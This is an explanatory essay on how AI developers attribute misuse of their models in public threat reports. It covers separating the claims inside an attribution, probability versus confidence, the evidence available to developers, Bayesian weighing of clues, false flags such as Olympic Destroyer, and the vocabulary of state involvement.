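# How AI developers should communicate confidence when they say who misused their models

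## What does a developer claim when it says who misused its model?

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic investigate customers who use their models for hacking, fraud, propaganda or surveillance. They sometimes publish threat reports, which are public accounts of misuse they found and stopped. A threat report usually covers what the users asked the model to do, what resulted, and who the users were. The last part is an attribution, a judgment about who carried out an activity or on whose behalf. Some attributions name only a country, while others name a company, a hacking group or a government.

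AI developers adopted this kind of report from security firms and social media platforms. In 2013 the security firm Mandiant traced a long hacking campaign to a unit of China's army. In 2017 Facebook said that a Russian company, the Internet Research Agency, was behind much of the abuse on its platform around the 2016 US election. In *How Does Facebook Investigate Cyber Threats and Information Operations?*, Facebook's security chief, Stamos (2018), wrote that deciding whether to publicly link activity to an organisation, government or individual is a challenge for both companies and governments.

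OpenAI began its series of reports in February 2024 with *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors*. For that report, the company worked with Microsoft and closed accounts associated with five groups: two from China and one each from Iran, North Korea and Russia. In May it published *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, on campaigns that try to sway opinion while hiding who runs them. Google published its first study of the misuse of its Gemini assistant in January 2025. Google found state-backed hacking groups from more than 20 countries among the users, according to TechTarget's *Google details adversarial AI activity on Gemini*. Anthropic followed in April with *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude*. By October 2025, when it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI alone had reported on more than 40 networks.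 All three companies have continued to publish reports. The most recent include Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, from September 2026, and Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, from 16 November 2026.

Many people outside these companies act on the findings. Security teams search their systems for the indicators of compromise that developers share, which are technical traces such as a domain or a file hash. Other developers compare the findings with their own. In October 2025, OpenAI linked an actor it had disrupted the year before to an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed, and credited Anthropic's detailed reporting for the match. Anthropic also shares some intelligence directly with government authorities when it thinks that is appropriate.

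Meta banned STOIC, an Israeli company that OpenAI named in May 2024, and sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to KQED's *OpenAI Thwarts Influence Operations by Russia, China and Israel*. Meta has its own investigators, so the ban may not have depended on OpenAI's findings, but it illustrates what a named company could lose.

Journalists also pick up these stories, which then affect more people. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August 2026, described accounts that promoted a self-described expert community called the International Burke Institute. The institute's website listed famous scholars as its experts. Of 36 articles that OpenAI sampled from the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. Two days later, *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that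 researchers said the institute had falsely claimed an affiliation with them. A careless sentence about "the people behind the institute" could have led readers to blame those researchers, who had misused nothing.

### Five claims inside one sentence

In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) argued that the meaning of "attribution" depends on the decision at hand. Investigators can attribute an attack to a machine, to the person pressing the keys, or to the party ultimately responsible. A network administrator who wants to block traffic needs to identify only the machine. A prosecutor needs to identify the person, and a foreign ministry mostly cares about the responsible party.

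For a developer, whose evidence starts with accounts, it helps to cut a little finer. A sentence such as "a government used our model to attack its critics" contains at least five claims:

1. These accounts belong together.
2. The operators are in this place.
3. They work for this organisation.
4. A state or client directs them.
5. They intended this harm.

Each needs its own support, because evidence for one can be nearly worthless for the next.

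When a developer says that accounts belong together, it defines a cluster, a set of accounts that investigators judge to have the same actor behind them. Developers often give clusters invented names, and they claim very little by doing so. OpenAI called the STOIC case "Zero Zeno" and remarked that it had technically disrupted the activity, not the company. It can also be hard to decide which accounts belong in a cluster. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that an X account tied to one Chinese operation had posted the same images of the Philippine president as accounts from an earlier operation, but investigators judged the overlap insufficient to establish a connection.

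Identifying the country an operation came from does not show that its government was involved, and some of the people involved may be elsewhere. OpenAI judged that the accounts promoting the Burke Institute very likely originated in Russia, but it also found traces of a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute at conferences. It could not determine how those people, the institute and the operators in Russia were related.

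A developer may also say who the operators work for. In the June 2026 report, OpenAI placed two clusters in China with similar confidence but could suggest an employer for only one. It thought that cluster's operators were likely staff at a private technology company with provincial governments as clients. The other cluster's operators used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution, if any, they belonged to.

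Direction means control or tasking by a state or client, and it is easy to confuse with shared interests. A patriotic volunteer and a paid contractor can post identical comments. Even proof that a firm works for a government doesn't show that the government ordered a particular campaign, because the firm may also run campaigns for other customers, or on its own initiative to win the next contract. Anthropic faced this problem in its first report, which described a banned actor who sold influence campaigns to clients in several countries and ran more than 100 social media accounts. The political messages were consistent with what Anthropic expected of state-affiliated campaigns, but it said it had not confirmed that attribution.

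A developer making a claim about intent has to specify whose intent it means. In October 2026 OpenAI described a research centre in Latin America that Russian operatives appeared to control through a fabricated identity. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre's local staff seem not to have known whom they were working for and to have done their research in good faith. The claim that "the people who worked for this operation meant to deceive" would therefore be true of only some of them.

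Some of these claims can be much more certain than others. Suppose a developer finds 14 accounts that write comments against a fishing treaty. The investigators suspect that Brightwater, a marketing firm in the fictional country of Norland, runs the accounts and that Norland's fisheries ministry is behind the firm. They estimate the probability of each claim, assuming the claims above it are true.

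| Claim | What the investigators have | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One actor runs the accounts | All 14 paste from the same numbered list of comments; one bank card pays for 11 of them | 98% |
| The operators are in Norland | They write in its language during its office hours; two logins come straight from its capital | 90% |
| They work for Brightwater | One user uploads a timesheet with the firm's letterhead | 70% |
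| The ministry directs them | The comments match the ministry's position; Brightwater has done other work for it | 40% |
| They meant to block the treaty | One draft plan mentions the vote; the timesheets only count comments posted | 50% |

The chance that the ministry had Brightwater run this campaign from Norland is the product of the first four figures, 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.40, or about 25%. With intent added, the chance that the whole story is true is about 12%. The chance that the ministry is behind the accounts by *some* route is higher than 25%, since it might have hired a different contractor. So the investigators can be almost sure that they have found a coordinated campaign and still think this account of who ordered it is probably wrong. A journalist who reads the report quickly and writes "Norland's government used AI to sink fishing treaty" is treating the claims in the bottom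 two rows as if they were as certain as the top one.

### Probability and confidence level

Each figure in the table is the probability that a claim is true, given the evidence. Analysts also use a second measure, the confidence level, which rates how good the basis for a judgment is, usually as low, moderate or high. It depends on factors such as the amount and reliability of the evidence and whether the sources are independent of one another.

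Two estimates can give the same probability but deserve different levels of confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and we hold that estimate with high confidence because we know a great deal about coins. For a visibly bent coin that nobody has ever tossed, 50% is also a sensible estimate if we have no reason to favour either side, but our confidence is low. Suppose we toss each coin ten times and both give seven heads. The estimate for the fair coin hardly moves. For the bent coin, someone who started out treating every possible bias as equally plausible should now put the chance of heads at (7 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 67%. Low confidence means, roughly, that the next piece of evidence could change the estimate a lot.

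The 40% for ministry direction could change greatly with one new piece of evidence. An invoice from the ministry for these comments would send it close to 100%, and an invoice from a private fishing company would send it close to zero. Most unexpected evidence would have little effect on the 98% for the cluster. A claim can also have a high probability but low confidence, as when its only support is a single tip from a usually reliable partner. Confidence can also be high when the probability is low, which is useful to know if the claim is a popular rumour. Everyday English blurs the difference between probability and confidence, because "we are confident that they did it" sounds like a statement about how likely it is. Official intelligence standards therefore keep the two scales separate.

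Whether anyone should trust a developer's stated probabilities depends on its calibration, which is how closely those probabilities match how often its claims are true. If a developer is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred claims it puts at 80% are true.

### What the errors cost

If a developer names the wrong party, it harms that party first. A firm may lose its customers and its accounts on every platform. A private person may lose a job or face harassment or arrest, and has little means of answering a large company. If the developer wrongly names a government, other governments may impose sanctions on that state or retaliate against it. Meanwhile, the real operators carry on, and if they planted evidence to make someone else look responsible (a false flag), they learn that the tactic works.

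Overstatement is a different error, because an overstated claim may turn out true. Suppose the developer in the invented case announces without qualification that the ministry ordered Brightwater's campaign, and a leak later proves it right. The developer was lucky, because its evidence was thin. If readers then trust similar announcements based on equally thin evidence, they will be misled about three times in four, and once they find out, they may also discount announcements based on good evidence.

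Caution also has drawbacks, which are harder to see because nobody complains about a name that a report left out. Defenders who know only that "an actor" misused a model cannot tell whether they are among that actor's usual targets. Nobody could have matched Anthropic's case to OpenAI's earlier one if Anthropic had kept the details to itself. The unwitting researchers in Latin America had an interest in learning who paid them. Eichensehr observed in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that attributions from outside government are often faster and more detailed, and fill gaps where governments choose not to attribute.

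The certainty a developer needs therefore depends on what it is about to do. Suppose it believes a claim with probability *p*. Let *L* be the harm from acting if the claim is false, and *M* the harm from holding back if it is true. The expected harm is (1 − *p*)*L* from acting and *pM* from holding back, so acting is better once *p* exceeds *L* / (*L* + *M*). A mistaken ban is a nuisance that an appeal can usually undo, while a malicious account left open keeps doing damage. If leaving the account open does four times as much harm as a mistaken ban, the developer should ban at anything above 20%. With naming, a mistaken accusation does more harm than silence. If wrongly naming a ministry does 19 times as much harm as staying silent about a guilty one, the threshold is 95%. These ratios are invented and people will disagree about the real ones, but it is hard to think of plausible values that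 would put the two thresholds close together.

Banning an account also requires fewer of the five claims, because breaking the rules is grounds for a ban whoever owns the account. In July 2018, in the case Stamos was writing about, Facebook shut down 32 pages and accounts without naming a group behind them. In October 2025 OpenAI banned a cluster of Korean-language accounts that were developing malware. Their activity fitted what the security community knows of North Korean hackers, but OpenAI wrote that it was "not able to independently make an attribution". Sometimes location alone is enough, since OpenAI does not allow access from North Korea, China or Russia. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists attribution as a step investigators take "where the evidence allows", but places no such condition on banning accounts.

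Some bans are harder to decide. Many of the requests OpenAI sees fall into what it calls a gray zone, such as translating a text or debugging code, where the same prompt could come from an ordinary programmer or a thief. The developer then has to look at the whole pattern of behaviour, and its judgment of whether anything is wrong depends partly on who it thinks the actor is. If it is mistaken about identity, it can lock out a legitimate customer, though this does much less harm than a false public accusation.

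The formula also treats naming as all or nothing, but a developer can publish a name together with its doubts. For example, it could say that Brightwater was probably responsible (the first three rows of the table multiply to 62%) and that the client is unknown. This reduces the harm from a wrong attribution only to the extent that readers take in the "probably", and the word may do little to help a firm named in a headline.

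## What evidence does a developer have about who an actor is?

An AI developer investigating a cluster can draw on its account records and conversation logs. The account records hold the email address or phone number from sign-up, the payment details and the network address behind each login. The conversation logs hold whatever the users typed and uploaded, which may amount to months of somebody's office work.

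Developers lack much of the evidence that is usually available in hacking cases. In an interview with First Draft, *Facebook's ex-security chief on disinformation campaigns*, Stamos pointed out that a disinformation campaign is a technically correct use of a platform. It leaves no malware to analyse, and the companies hold almost all the technical data. Most chatbot misuse is similar. The developer also sees only the early part of an operation. Anthropic often sees an influence campaign while the operators are still planning it, but relies on public research and other companies' data to learn how they later used the material.

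An AI developer has nothing comparable to the range of sources American investigators used in Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US government networks that came to light in 1998. The investigators began with forensic data and added intercepted communications, human informants and past overhead images of suspect buildings, to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014), an influential account of how investigators attribute attacks, uses the case as an example of a wide "aperture", the intelligence community's word for the range of sources an investigator can draw on.

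Rid and Buchanan divided an investigation into three levels. The technical level covers how the attackers got in, the operational level covers the design of the attack and the profile of the attacker, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic level, where even a lot of technical detail doesn't necessarily reduce it.

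### Account records

Sign-up, payment and network data are much better for connecting accounts than for identifying the person behind them. Anthropic traced roughly 70 seemingly independent news sites to a single operator because they shared the same hosting. But Stamos warned against simply blaming the owner of the internet address behind a malicious account, because attackers commonly rent commercial servers or work through computers they have broken into. A payment card can also be misleading, since it may be stolen or belong to an employer who doesn't know what the employee is doing.

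Many users also connect through a VPN, a service that relays their traffic so that the developer sees the VPN's address instead of theirs. Anthropic found influence operators who combined VPNs with foreign phone numbers and a rotating set of accounts. But people in countries the developer doesn't serve also ordinarily use VPNs to get access, even if they only want help with homework, so using one is poor evidence of bad intent.

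Resellers cause a problem more specific to AI services. A reseller obtains access to a model, honestly or not, and sells it to many customers, whose requests may all arrive through one account. An investigator who mistakes the account for a single actor could describe a person who doesn't exist, with one customer's language, another's targets and a third's working hours. Sometimes the customers are victims themselves. Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that sold cheap access to what it claimed was Claude, secretly passed the requests to a different company's model, and stole its customers' Anthropic credentials.

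Stolen API keys can make account records misleading. An API key is a code that lets a program use the model and charges the use to the key's owner. A thief who has one can use the model for free, and the activity appears under the owner's name. Anthropic found a French-speaking hacktivist who attacked European political parties, media and think tanks for a month entirely on stolen keys. In another case, extortionists used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account records in such cases accurately show whose key was used, but not who used it, so a developer that published the account holder's name would be accusing someone whose key had been stolen.

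### Language and working hours

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small set of accounts, nicknamed "Silver Lining Playbook", that drafted emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails offered paid consulting work and claimed to come from Nimbus Hub Consulting, a company in Hong Kong. OpenAI doubted that location and concluded that the accounts likely originated in China. The users wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese, the standard script in mainland China, whereas Hong Kong typically uses Traditional characters. They were mostly active during mainland business hours and used VPNs, and one account drafted an email in the name of a Shanghai public relations organisation.

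That conclusion seems reasonable, though some of the evidence is weaker than it appears. Hong Kong and the mainland share a time zone, so business hours don't distinguish them. Simplified characters point to the mainland, but many people from the mainland live in Hong Kong. Singapore also shares the time zone and uses Simplified characters, so the hours and the characters fit an office there about as well. The VPNs are slight evidence against Singapore, where OpenAI offers its service and users have less need for one. Holidays would be a better test than hours. Mainland China designates certain weekend days as working days to make up for long public holidays, and a team that worked on those weekend days but no others would be hard to place in Singapore.

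OpenAI said it didn't know whether the users had sent the emails or whether anyone had replied, and it acknowledged that some of the requests resembled ordinary recruitment. It did not name an agency or an employer.

Working hours have nonetheless helped in other cases. When the United States indicted five Chinese army officers in 2014, prosecutors said the operators switched off their attack infrastructure at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, on a schedule that matched working hours in Shanghai. Rid and Buchanan, who cite the case, add that such patterns are easy to fake. They say the same of language, though they still consider it worth studying. In Careto, spying software discovered in 2014, researchers found Spanish slang that they thought a non-native speaker would be unlikely to use. Slang is probably weaker evidence now, because anyone can ask a chatbot for it.

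### What users say and upload

Users sometimes tell the model who they are. In a romance scam that OpenAI traced to Cambodia, a few users asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". This is fairly good evidence, because the remark was incidental to the request and it's hard to think why anyone would make it up. The same network's messages suggested that it was taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI said it could not verify this, and people who write performance reports have good reason to inflate the figures.

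Users' claims about who they are deserve less trust when those claims help them get something. Someone who wants help with an intrusion may claim, sometimes truthfully, to be a student or a licensed security tester. Instructions that a user pastes in from somebody else can be more revealing. In an operation that praised Russia to African audiences, the user wrote mostly in English but occasionally pasted in instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager. This suggests that the user worked for a Russian-speaking boss, but it doesn't identify the organization.

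Uploaded documents are often the most specific evidence a developer has. OpenAI banned a user whom it linked to Chinese law enforcement and who had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what the reports called "cyber special operations" against critics of the government. The reports described hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. OpenAI's investigators then searched the open internet and found activity consistent with some of the tactics described in the reports. This check was useful because it added evidence that the user had not supplied. This evidence supports the claim that such operations took place more than it supports the staffing figures.

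A genuine document can also mislead a developer about the person who uploaded it. Hackers routinely handle other people's files, so a ministry's letterhead in a hacker's account may be stolen. It may also be there for use in a forgery. Anthropic found that a Russian-speaking propagandist in the Central African Republic had forged communications from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry, working from original design files. Someone who saw only those files could easily have concluded that the user worked for the ministry.

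Personal details can help an investigator link a hacker to a real person and an organisation. In 2014 the security firm CrowdStrike started with a hacker's nickname, "cpyy", and used registration data to find a real name. It then found a photo album with an "office" folder, where pictures showed military hats and a recognisable building in Shanghai, the headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing, but noted that leading security firms disagree about how far to rely on research into individuals.

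Developers often have weaker evidence about which organisation a person works for than about who the person is. Anthropic investigated a Chinese-speaking hacking group, probably in Changsha, and identified two of its members as undergraduates. One had been an intern at a Chinese security company and was interviewing at another for a job in offensive hacking. These details are compatible with a state contract, a private venture or an ambitious student project.

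### Targets and skill

An actor's choice of targets is a clue to who would want the results. Stolen card numbers suggest criminals, and stolen military plans suggest an intelligence service. But several parties may want the same thing, and investigators have to make assumptions about what a foreign government wants. *Improving Intelligence Analysis*, the closing chapter of a well-known manual for intelligence analysts, advises treating assumptions about another country's national interest as especially critical and asking whether different assumptions would change the conclusion.

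An investigator's conclusion also depends on which targets they examine. The Changsha group scanned foreign government networks and collected material that Anthropic thought matched state intelligence priorities. But Anthropic says that when the group's members broke into networks by hand, they targeted only victims inside China. A report that mentioned only the scanning would make the group look much more like a foreign espionage unit.

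Investigators could once also infer something about an actor from the skill an operation required. Rid and Buchanan thought that very few governments and no private group could have tested Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Anthropic's September 2026 report says that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. In its cases, a lone hacktivist, separate criminal groups and a state espionage operator all attacked many victims in campaigns that would have needed a skilled team a year earlier. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they don't show how often inferring identity from skill fails. But they are enough to make "only a state could have done this" a bad argument when an operation was hard because it needed skill or labour. It is still a decent argument when the operation needed something a model can't provide,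 such as centrifuges to practise on.

### Matches and tips

A developer can also compare its findings with what others have published. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster that used ChatGPT to draft phishing emails and help write malware. At least one user had registered with an email address that had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. The activity overlapped with that of two groups that the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity were already tracking, and parts of the code resembled malware that both firms had described.

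The email address is the strongest evidence. There is almost no chance that an unrelated person would sign up with the same address, so the remaining doubts are whether somebody else had taken over the mailbox and whether the earlier reporting was right. But the address directly links only the account or accounts registered with it, and OpenAI needs other evidence to tie the rest of the cluster to them. It also leads to a group with an invented name (UNK_DROPPITCH in Proofpoint's case and UTA0388 in Volexity's), so OpenAI depends on those firms being right about who the group is. For the connection to China, OpenAI cited the users' Chinese and their targets, which included Taiwan's semiconductor industry, American academics and think tanks, and groups critical of the Chinese Communist Party.

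Other matches are weaker evidence, because anyone can copy a piece of code or a distinctive file name once a firm publishes it, and many hackers use the same free tools.

Some investigations begin with a tip. Meta gave OpenAI the lead for the operation aimed at African audiences. Anthropic found the propagandist in the Central African Republic after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, and says that the project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. A tip like this can help investigators see much more, but they have to be careful how they count it as evidence. If a tipster names a suspect and the developer later cites the tipster's own article as confirmation, the developer still has only one outside source. Investigators who know the suspect's name in advance may also interpret ambiguous logs to fit that suspect.

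### How much each clue is worth

Suppose a developer bans another cluster from the fictional country of Norland for drafting deceptive emails to exiled critics of its government. The investigators have concluded that the actor is either a unit of Norland's security service or a private contractor. In similar cases they have found contractors four times as often as state units, so before looking at the details of this case they put the odds of a state unit at 1 to 4, a probability of 20%.

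For each piece of evidence, they then estimate a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the actor is a state unit than if it is a contractor.

| Evidence | Reasoning | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The users write in Norland's language | Both would employ local people | 1 |
| They work office hours | Contractors are slightly less regular | 1.2 |
| They target exiled critics | Most contractors have other work to do | 4 |
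| They use the security service's report templates | Few contractors have them | 5 |

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, says to multiply the starting odds by the ratios:

1/4 × 1 × 1.2 × 4 × 5 = 6

The odds are now 6 to 1 in favour of a state unit, which is a probability of 6/7, or about 86%.

This is too high if the targets and the templates are related. Multiplying the ratios assumes that, for a given kind of actor, seeing one piece of evidence doesn't make the others more likely. But a contractor that targets exiled critics is probably working for the government, which may well have given it the templates. If 60% of state units and 12% of contractors in general would use the templates, the ratio is 5, as in the table. Among contractors that target exiles, the figure might be 40%. Once the investigators know about the targets, the ratio for the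 templates is therefore only 60/40, or 1.5, and the combined ratio for the two clues is 4 × 1.5 = 6 instead of 20. The odds are then 1/4 × 1.2 × 6 = 1.8, or about 64%.

All four items in the table are consistent with a state unit, but the language is no evidence for the unit over a contractor, and the working hours are hardly any. The same language would be strong evidence for the unit if the alternative were a criminal gang from another continent. A report could truthfully say that all four items are consistent with a state unit, but a reader might well become nearly certain as a result. Evidence that is "consistent with" an explanation supports it only weakly unless it fits the rival explanations worse, and readers can't judge that without knowing which rivals the investigators considered.

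Rid and Buchanan would probably object to this calculation, since they held that no routine can calculate or quantify attribution and warned that mathematical formalism can hide a lack of insight. They have a point, because nobody measured the 4 or the 5. The starting odds are uncertain too. If the investigators had begun at 10%, the final figure would be 44%, and if they had begun at 50%, it would be 88%. It would be silly to publish "64%" as though it were a measurement. The arithmetic is still useful because it makes double counting easier to spot than it is in a paragraph that lists one suspicious fact after another.

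### Rival explanations

Intelligence analysts have a method for the same problem that doesn't require numbers. Heuer (1999) called it the analysis of competing hypotheses in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book published by the CIA. He advised analysts to start by listing the possible explanations, preferably in a group with different perspectives, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities. They then draw up a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side, and ask how well each item separates the hypotheses, which Heuer called its "diagnosticity". An item that fits every hypothesis equally well, like the language in the Norland case, is of no use. Analysts are supposed to favour the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, which may not be the one with the most evidence for it.

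Analysis of competing hypotheses is popular with intelligence agencies, but it did not do especially well in a 2019 experiment. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) tested it on 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, half of whom learned the method first. All 50 then judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 facts about him and the size of each tribe. The correct tribe made up 30% of the population, while another made up 45%. Nine of the 25 trained analysts chose correctly, compared with 8 of the 24 untrained analysts whose answers could be scored.

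The training did change how people worked. Twenty of the trained analysts considered how diagnostic the evidence was, compared with 8 of the untrained. But only 3 of them used the sizes of the tribes, compared with 13 of the untrained. The method has no step for starting odds, and analysts who followed it apparently tended to forget them. This was a small experiment with inexperienced analysts and an artificial puzzle, so it can't settle whether the method helps in real investigations. But it suggests an easy way to improve the method by writing down how common each kind of actor is before filling in the matrix.

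An investigator who never lists the right hypothesis can't find it with either the matrix or the likelihood ratios. In the Norland case, the developer might have overlooked the possibility that the actor was a security officer moonlighting for a private client. Such an officer would have the official templates and might well keep them open at work.

### Olympic Destroyer

In February 2018, somebody exploited the fact that investigators might leave out a hypothesis like that. Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, and took the Games' website offline, so visitors couldn't print their tickets.

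Researchers soon found resemblances to the work of several known groups, which Cisco's security research group, Talos, reviewed that month. A file name and an unusual way of erasing large files resembled the work of Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. About 18.5% of the code matched a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group, but that tool was based on a program anyone can download. One function for generating encryption keys had previously been found only in the malware of another Chinese group, APT10. Other features resembled NotPetya, malware that had caused enormous damage in 2017. Talos pointed out that the real culprits could have copied the Lazarus features, which were publicly documented, and it declined to name anyone.

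The best evidence against Lazarus was a "Rich header", a little-known record that Microsoft's software tools insert into the programs they build. It lists the tools used and how many components each one produced. The header in the part of Olympic Destroyer that erased files was identical to one in an earlier Lazarus program. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag*, the security firm's researchers tentatively concluded that Lazarus was responsible. But the motive and some of the methods didn't fit, so they checked the header against the code by hand.

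According to Securelist, Kaspersky's research blog, the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools came out, and it began with code that only the 2010 version of Visual Studio produces. Someone had copied the header from a Lazarus program into this one. The researchers also found another version of the malware, apparently built shortly after the attack, with a header that looked genuine. They suspected that the attackers had been in a hurry and had forgotten to fake it.

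An unrelated group that wasn't imitating Lazarus would be extremely unlikely to produce an identical header, so the likelihood ratio favoring Lazarus over such a group would run into the thousands. But a group imitating Lazarus would produce the same header on purpose, so the ratio between Lazarus and an imitator is about 1. The mismatch between the header and the code distinguished the two, because Lazarus had no reason to forge its own header so badly.

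Exposing the false flag discredited the best evidence against Lazarus but didn't show who had planted it. More than two years later, the UK government's *UK exposes series of Russian cyber attacks against Olympic and Paralympic Games* (2020) attributed the attack to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, and said the GRU had tried to pass itself off as North Korean and Chinese hackers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) announced an indictment that accuses two of the six officers of developing parts of Olympic Destroyer, but no court has tested the charges.

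A user who expects an AI developer to investigate could easily plant false clues. It takes a minute to upload a document with a foreign letterhead, and not much longer to write prompts in another language. Keeping up the pretence through months of timesheets, complaints about the boss and requests to fix a spreadsheet would be much more work. Developers can reasonably trust a large body of routine material more than one perfect document, but they should still be cautious, because Kaspersky's researchers began with a clue that looked perfect.

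### What a company should rely on

Stamos published his account of Facebook's approach a few months after the Olympics. He sorted the evidence into four types: political motives, coordination between actors, their tools and methods, and technical forensics. He gave coordination more weight when it involved a secret. Two groups that both hold stolen data before it becomes public are probably connected, but two groups that talk on an open forum may not be.

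Stamos used the scheme to explain why Facebook named nobody when it removed the 32 pages and accounts in July 2018. The obvious suspect was the Internet Research Agency, because one of its known accounts had been an administrator of a page that the new group controlled. Facebook did not think this was enough, because genuine political groups had also interacted with the agency's content. Some of the methods matched too, but Facebook and others had described them publicly, so anyone could have copied them. The forensic evidence was too weak for high confidence. Stamos concluded that the new group might be the agency with better security or somebody else.

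He was stricter about political motives. He thought governments could reasonably compare an operation with a foreign state's known goals, but that a company should not comment publicly based on such comparisons, because it lacks the intercepts, informants and specialist analysts to make them properly. AI developers have not followed this advice. When OpenAI wrote that the phishing cluster showed signs "consistent with cyber operations conducted to service PRC intelligence requirements", the choice of targets was a large part of its evidence.

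OpenAI had better evidence than political motive alone, since it also had the email address and the malware. It could also read its users' requests, which gave it a view of their aims that Facebook often lacked. But the email address and the malware connect the users only to a known hacking group. Linking that group to the needs of the Chinese state still requires a judgment about what the state wants, so Stamos's objection applies fully to that step.

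## How can a developer tell what an actor intended or who directed it?

Claims about intent and direction are usually the hardest to support, because the best evidence for them seldom passes through a model. A client can order a campaign by phone or in person, so the operators may already have their instructions when they open a chatbot. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic concluded that influence operators in Kenya and the Central African Republic had decided much of the plan or message before they wrote a prompt.

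Prompts show what someone asked for but only sometimes show why. The Kenyan operator asked for batches of 50 posts, many of which praised the energy minister for stopping a rise in electricity prices. A party official, an advertising agency or an enthusiastic supporter could have made that request. The operator also used the same template to promote retail brands, which makes an agency more likely but doesn't identify its client.

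### Degrees of state involvement

*The Spectrum of National Responsibility for Cyberattacks* (Healey, 2011) proposed a scale with ten degrees of government involvement in an operation, whereas people often talk as though a government either is or isn't behind one. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012) presented the scale to policymakers as a brief for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank.

| Category | What the government does |
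|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop an attack by private parties |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but can't |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and takes no action |
| State-encouraged | Encourages private attackers as a matter of policy |
| State-shaped | Gives them some support |
| State-coordinated | Coordinates them, for example by suggesting operational details |
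| State-ordered | Directs them to attack on its behalf |
| State-rogue-conducted | Has lost control of some of its own cyber forces, which carry out the attack |
| State-executed | Attacks with forces under its direct control |
| State-integrated | Attacks with its own forces and private proxies together |

TaoSecurity's *Spectrum of State Responsibility* (2012), a security blog post, praised the scale nine months after the brief came out, but the blogger hadn't heard anyone use the terms. Developers mostly use other words. Anthropic describes various actors as "state-aligned", "state-linked", "state-nexus" and "state-directed", and some of these are hard to place on Healey's scale.

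"Aligned" doesn't belong in the table because it describes how an actor's content or targets compare with a government's interests. An aligned actor could be in any row, including the top one. For example, a government may be trying to arrest a patriotic hacker who is aligned with it.

"Linked" means that there is some connection, such as a contract, a former job or a shared server, so it rules out very little. "Sponsored" ought to mean that the state provides money, tools or other support, which starts at "state-shaped". But security firms also call a government's own hacking units state-sponsored, so the word can cover nearly every category from "state-shaped" down.

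"Directed" is the strictest of the four terms. It fits the state-ordered, state-executed and state-integrated categories. State-coordinated is a borderline case, since a suggestion from a security service may be hard to refuse. "Directed" would be wrong for a rogue unit, whose operators are government employees but aren't following the state's orders.

"Direction" also has a legal meaning. Australia's 2020 position, reproduced by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, gives three examples of cyber activity for which a state is responsible: activity by its organs, by people exercising governmental authority, and by non-state actors under its direction or control. A developer that writes "directed" when it means "aligned" may therefore seem to accuse a government of breaking international law.

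Healey argued that "who is to blame?" can matter more to policymakers than "who did it?", and he wanted to hold nations responsible for major attacks that came from their territory. This makes sense for a minister who wants another government to shut down servers, but a developer that followed the same rule would blame governments for any misuse by their residents. A developer can still use Healey's categories to describe an actor's relationship with a government, and leave it to others to assign blame.

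### Serving an interest and taking orders

A fake-news operation in Bangladesh is one of the clearest examples of work that favoured a political party without any known direction from it. Anthropic traced the automated operation, which it labels GTG-54006, to one person in Gaibandha District. The operator generated at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories, all favouring the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Anthropic found no proof that the party directed or funded the work.

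The stories favoured a Bangladeshi opposition party, but that isn't good evidence that the party directed them. Some also suited India's interests, so the same reasoning would suggest that the operator worked for a foreign government too. A sincere supporter could have written the stories, and so could somebody who wanted advertising money from a partisan audience. Anthropic describes the activity as "on behalf of an opposition party", which suggests that the operator was the party's agent. "In support of" would have matched the evidence better.

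Another case, GTG-14010, involved a Chinese-speaking actor who profiled Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units, and offered people money to report on those units. Anthropic assessed with low confidence that the actor was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than a state security body acting directly. The best evidence for a contractor is that the actor also drafted bids and brochures to sell surveillance platforms to government offices, which an intelligence officer would have little reason to do.

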